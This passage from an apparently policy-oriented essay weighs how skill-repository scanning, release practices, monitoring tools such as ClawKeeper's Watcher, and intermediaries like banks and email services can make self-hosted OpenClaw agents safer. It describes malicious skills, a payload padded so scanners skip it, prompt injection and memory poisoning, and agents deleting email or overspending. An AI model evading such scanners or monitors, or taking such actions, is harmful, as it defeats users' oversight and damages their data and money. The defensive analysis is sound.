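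OpenClaw's foundation could report only what users and researchers told it. To count accidents properly, it would have to collect data from private computers, which many people who host their own agent would consider worse than the risk of an accident. The hobby developer would have even less to report and might be at work or asleep when the 24-hour reporting period began. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report vulnerabilities and incidents voluntarily without taking on new obligations, and that is probably as much as lawmakers can usefully ask of someone who maintains an agent in their spare time.

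## What project norms and intermediaries can do without new law

A norm is a practice that people keep up because others expect it and think less of anyone who drops it, such as a hobbyist reporting an accident when no law requires it. A default setting, by contrast, protects people who have never thought about it, and a company enforces a condition of access by refusing service. ClawHub, the repository of OpenClaw skills, relies on a norm when it publishes the results of its security scans and on a condition of access when it blocks downloads of skills it has judged malicious.

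Project norms and intermediaries can change faster than the law. The UK took six years to turn its voluntary code for household devices into binding rules, while ClawHub began scanning skills within weeks of the first reports of malicious ones.

### What ClawHub's scans catch

ClawHub sends each new skill to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines. A language model also reads the skill and describes what it does. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily in case a skill changes. OpenClaw says this is "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in plain English doesn't match any known virus.

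In June ClawHub added SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that looks for hidden instructions and other risks specific to agents. An AI reviewer called ClawScan now weighs the scanners' results and gives a verdict. OpenClaw reports that, of the first 67,453 skills, ClawScan rated 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Users who see warnings on more than a third of skills will probably learn to ignore them, as people do with approval prompts.

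Those verdicts can't show how accurate the scanners are. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the skills that ClawScan called malicious, but ClawScan had seen VirusTotal's results before deciding. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the verdicts as a "silver standard", to be checked against human judgement later.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more independent test of six scanners, some run with several language models, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows selected results.

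| Scanner and model | Used by ClawHub? | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | Yes | 7% | 0% |
| SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 | Yes | 69% | 7% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | Yes | 94% | 22% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | Yes | 86% | 8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | No | 93% | 6% |

ClawHub may run these scanners with other models, and the test didn't cover ClawScan's final verdict. Still, the best scanner overall was free, and no repository in the study used it. Running it on all 67,453 skills would cost about $78 at the prices Yang and colleagues give.

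False alarms would be a much bigger burden. Suppose 1% of 10,000 new skills are malicious. The best scanner would catch 93 of the 100 malicious skills, but it would also flag about 620 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly seven in eight flags would be wrong. Someone has to review the flags, and authors whose skills are wrongly flagged file appeals. Appeals already made up most of ClawHub's moderation cases in one month this spring.

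Ordinary users do little of this reviewing. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that 78% of skills on ClawHub had no stars and no comments. They also had two people label 180 skills by hand, and three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills those reviewers thought needed a closer look. These rates are rough because the skills came from a pool of only 276, and a skill can need a closer look without being malicious. Human reviewers could start with the most popular tenth of skills, which received 47% of all downloads in the study.

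### Whether malicious skills disappear

Removals from ClawHub are the clearest measured effect. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a copy of the repository made on 20 April. By 15 July, only 23 were still identifiable, and ClawHub had labelled 19 of these malicious and the other four suspicious. Two accounts had published 552 of the skills, all of which were gone, compared with about 69% of the other 75. Removal therefore looks less complete for publishers with only a few malicious skills. The records don't show how many people had installed the skills before they were removed.

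Between February and May, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. One hid its payload in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Removing a skill from a repository also doesn't delete the copies people have already installed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a credential-stealing skill on another repository, skills.sh, that had more than 1.7 million installations in July. Many of those may have been on automated servers, so the number of people affected could be much lower. The platforms removed the skill within twelve hours of being told, but the installed copies kept running. Agents could check their skills against a list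 of known malicious ones each time they start, much as Android phones check installed apps.

Scanning isn't yet a norm everywhere. Yang and colleagues found no scanner at SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files.

### Working in public and supporting older versions

In the post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, describes several practices the maintainers adopted. Two people now sign off on each release, which he used to do alone. Automated tests run the agent on every proposed change. The maintainers have also moved features out of the core program into plugins, so a compromised component reaches fewer users.

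Steinberger also wants people to earn more respect for fixing flaws than for reporting them. But reputation is easy to fake, as the contributors who copied other people's proposals showed. Cochran says the maintainers now look for evidence that takes more effort to produce, such as screenshots of tests and a transcript of the contributor's conversation with their coding agent.

The post says that new security reports have dropped significantly. Safer code may explain part of the drop, but the written description of OpenClaw's intended behaviour also gives people less reason to report that behaviour as a flaw.

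Fixes help only the people who install them, and a user who has had a bad update may put off the next one, even if it contains an important fix. In April, two OpenClaw releases caused enough trouble that Steinberger wrote a post titled "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week", which is listed on OpenClaw's site.

OpenClaw publishes a monthly "extended-stable" release, which adds security and reliability fixes to an older version. In *On the Road to LTS*, the project promises to support each one until the next is released, and for at least a month. Users have to choose this channel themselves, and the simpler of the two published commands installs the release but doesn't keep later updates on that channel. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly OpenClaw's users install security fixes, but in the early scans of exposed instances, most ran versions that lacked an available fix.

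Hardening guides leave even more to the user. *Securing OpenClaw*, by Auth0, which sells identity software, has five steps, starting with turning on the sandbox. roadmap.sh's *OpenClaw Security* has twelve and says never to install OpenClaw on a main computer, which is safer but requires a second machine. Auth0 also recommends giving the agent its own credentials, so that the user can cancel them without losing access to anything else. This is probably the most useful advice for a beginner, since it limits the damage from many kinds of accidents. No published figures show how many readers follow either guide.

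### ClawKeeper, a free tool the user must install

ClawKeeper is free software that adds three layers of protection to OpenClaw. The first is a set of written safety rules for the model. The second is a plugin that checks settings, records what the agent does and protects important configuration files. The third, the Watcher, is a separate copy of OpenClaw that monitors the agent. If the Watcher detects a dangerous command or an unusually long series of actions, it stops the agent or makes it ask the user for permission. Because the Watcher runs as a separate program, an attacker can't simply use a deceptive email to make the agent uninstall it.

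*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a free safety tool of the same name against 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories such as prompt injection, dangerous commands and malicious skills. The researchers ran each attack on a clean installation of OpenClaw with the Chinese model GLM-5, and two people judged whether the tool had stopped the attack without interfering with legitimate work. ClawKeeper succeeded 85% to 90% of the time in each category. Seven other free tools succeeded 45% to 70% of the time, and none covered more than three categories.

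These results are promising, but the researchers wrote both the tool and the attacks. With only 20 attacks per category, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 97%. The comparison also leaves out OpenClaw with no added protection, so some of the successes may be due to GLM-5 refusing attacks by itself. A test on harmless tasks would have shown how often ClawKeeper interrupts ordinary work.

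Another group's test of the Watcher was less favourable. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that plant a false instruction in an agent's long-term memory, where it affects later tasks. They adapted the Watcher and three other defences to this problem. Each reduced attacks in some settings but in others let many through or stopped the agent from doing its job. Ma and colleagues were promoting a defence of their own, and ClawKeeper's designers hadn't built the Watcher for this attack.

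Users have to know that ClawKeeper exists and install it themselves. Installation is short because the agent can set up the Watcher by following instructions in a text file. Running the Watcher on the same computer as the agent takes about as much computing power as running two copies of OpenClaw. The Watcher can run on a remote server instead, but then the user's conversations and files pass through that server. ClawKeeper therefore suits fairly skilled users who are already worried about safety, but it doesn't help beginners who never change the defaults.

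Developers could instead build protection into the agent. SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw designed for security, does this but offers fewer features. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) found that 26 of its 406 test attacks didn't apply to SeClaw because it lacked the features they targeted. Leaving out a feature prevents attacks that rely on it, but this only suits people who don't need the feature.

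### Consumer Reports and public testing

An independent tester could give secure agents a reputation that buyers notice. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, is working with Stanford University on "loyal agents", which serve their users' interests rather than a seller's. One of Unit 42's five skills shows why loyalty matters. It offered advice on banks and brokers but sent users to them through links that earned its author a commission. It didn't steal or delete any files, so a user might never have noticed.

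Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists three research questions: how agents can make transactions securely, what legal duties they should owe their users, and how to ensure they follow their users' preferences. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Visa were among the organisations at its second workshop. The participants committed to developing benchmarks and evaluation methods, but the project's account of the workshop contains no test results. Companies that help design a test may favour one their own products pass, so it would help if Consumer Reports chose the final tasks itself.

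For now, most published tests come from academic researchers and cover OpenClaw and its variants, which anyone can install and attack. For example, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 61 of 205 attacks succeeded against a variant called ArkClaw. Half of the attempts to collect information about the system worked, while all 14 attempts in another category failed. A shopper comparing Muse with Dots would need results from the same attacks on both, written in plain language.

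### What each intermediary can enforce

An agent can affect an email account or a bank balance only through another company's service. That company can refuse the agent's requests, so its controls work even if the user has configured the agent badly.

**Model providers** can limit spending on a key or revoke it. GitHub scans public code for leaked keys and notifies the companies that issued them, and OpenAI tells developers that it may disable any publicly leaked key it finds. This could save a careless hobbyist from a large bill without any action on their part. But a key that leaks through an exposed instance may never appear in public code, and revoking the key doesn't stop a thief from using the owner's email.

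**Email services** can offer narrower permissions and keep deleted mail. Gmail lets an app request permission to read mail without changing it. A broader permission lets an app archive messages and move them to the trash, but not delete them permanently. An agent with that permission could still disorganize an inbox, but the owner could normally recover messages from the trash. Gmail's permission to create drafts also allows the app to send them, so a user who wants an agent that only drafts replies has to rely on another program to block sending.

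Hosts can offer installations with protective settings already on. The cloud company DigitalOcean offers a one-click version of OpenClaw with firewall rules, a required access token and a container to isolate the agent's commands. Nvidia's NemoClaw could be a template for other hosts. But according to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), such defences mostly confine an agent or look for known dangers, and don't check that each action matches what the user wanted. A locked-down server would therefore not have protected Summer Yue's email.

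**Banks and card companies** can cap spending. Privacy.com, an American service, issues virtual cards with user-set limits and declines charges above them. A $200 limit would have blocked the $900 chair from the earlier example, but not an unwanted chair at $199. The user also has to prevent the agent from using their main card, which a browser could fill in at checkout if its details are saved.

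In most of these examples, the user still has to pick the narrow permission or set the limit. Intermediaries could help many more people by making the cautious option the default, such as read-only access for mailbox connections.

### How web encryption became normal

Web encryption is a useful precedent because it spread to most websites without each owner deciding to adopt it. A site needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, which browsers show as "https". Ten years ago, many owners had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it. Small sites often went without one, and the risk fell on their visitors.

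In December 2015 a non-profit called Let's Encrypt opened a service that issued free certificates. A program on the site's server proves that it controls the address, for example by publishing a file there, and then receives a certificate that lasts 90 days and that it can renew automatically. Many hosting companies, including WordPress.com, built this into their services. In 2016 WordPress.com switched on encryption for all the sites it hosted, and the owners didn't have to do anything.

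Browser makers added pressure. From July 2018 Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure", so a site without a certificate looked worse to its visitors. According to Let's Encrypt, which uses data from the Firefox browser, the share of page loads with encryption changed as follows:

| Date | Share of page loads encrypted worldwide |
|---|---|
| Late 2015 | About 40% |
| June 2017 | 58% |
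| February 2020 | 81% |

By February 2020 Let's Encrypt was serving about 192 million websites on a yearly budget of $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site. It caused only part of the increase in encryption, which was already spreading before 2015, and Google had started favouring encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014. The free certificates, the hosts' defaults and the browser warnings also arrived too close together to separate their effects neatly.

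The precedent suggests that a norm can spread quickly if the protection is free and automatic, and if a few large intermediaries put pressure on those who lack it. A written guide to installing certificates would probably have achieved much less.

Most site owners gave up nothing by adopting certificates, because an encrypted page looks and works the same as an unencrypted one. Some controls on agents, such as automatic security updates and keeping deleted mail recoverable for a month, also take little away from users. But many users would turn off a sandbox that broke some of their tasks. Sandboxes are also harder to check for, since an email service can't detect whether an agent on someone's laptop is running in one, whereas a browser can detect whether a site uses encryption.

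A website's encryption certificate protects the connection but doesn't show that the site's owner is honest. People can misread it as a sign that the site is safe, and criminals soon obtained free certificates for fraudulent sites. A clean scan on ClawHub could give the same false reassurance.

### What users give up to intermediaries

A company that can stop dangerous agents can also stop harmless ones by mistake. If a model provider wrongly disables an API key, every task that depends on it stops, and a solo user can do little to speed up an appeal. To limit fraud or repeated mistakes, the company may also want to examine more of what its customers ask their agents to do.

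Intermediaries may have commercial reasons to be strict with other companies' agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon for its users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity called this bullying. Amazon has good reason to want to know when a program is using a customer's account, but it also has its own shopping assistant. A court or a customer can't easily tell which motive matters more.

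Google faces a similar conflict over Gmail, since it offers its own AI assistant. It reviews outside apps that request access to people's mail, and apps that store the mail on their own servers also need an independent security assessment. That protects users, but a large company can pay for an assessment far more easily than a volunteer can. Google could defend such a rule more easily if it published the same requirements for its own agent and let someone else check that the agent meets them.

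People who host their own agent can avoid Google's review by creating credentials for personal use. This lets small projects keep operating, but it also leaves many of the users with the weakest default settings outside the review.

Intermediaries have the least control over fully local software. If someone runs OpenClaw with a free model on their own computer and lets it work only on their own files, there is no key to revoke, no host to choose the settings and no bank to refuse a payment. Only the computer's operating system could stop that agent from deleting the family photos. macOS already requires apps to get the user's permission before they open the Documents or Desktop folder. But a user who has given the command-line program access has usually also given it to the agent running inside that program.
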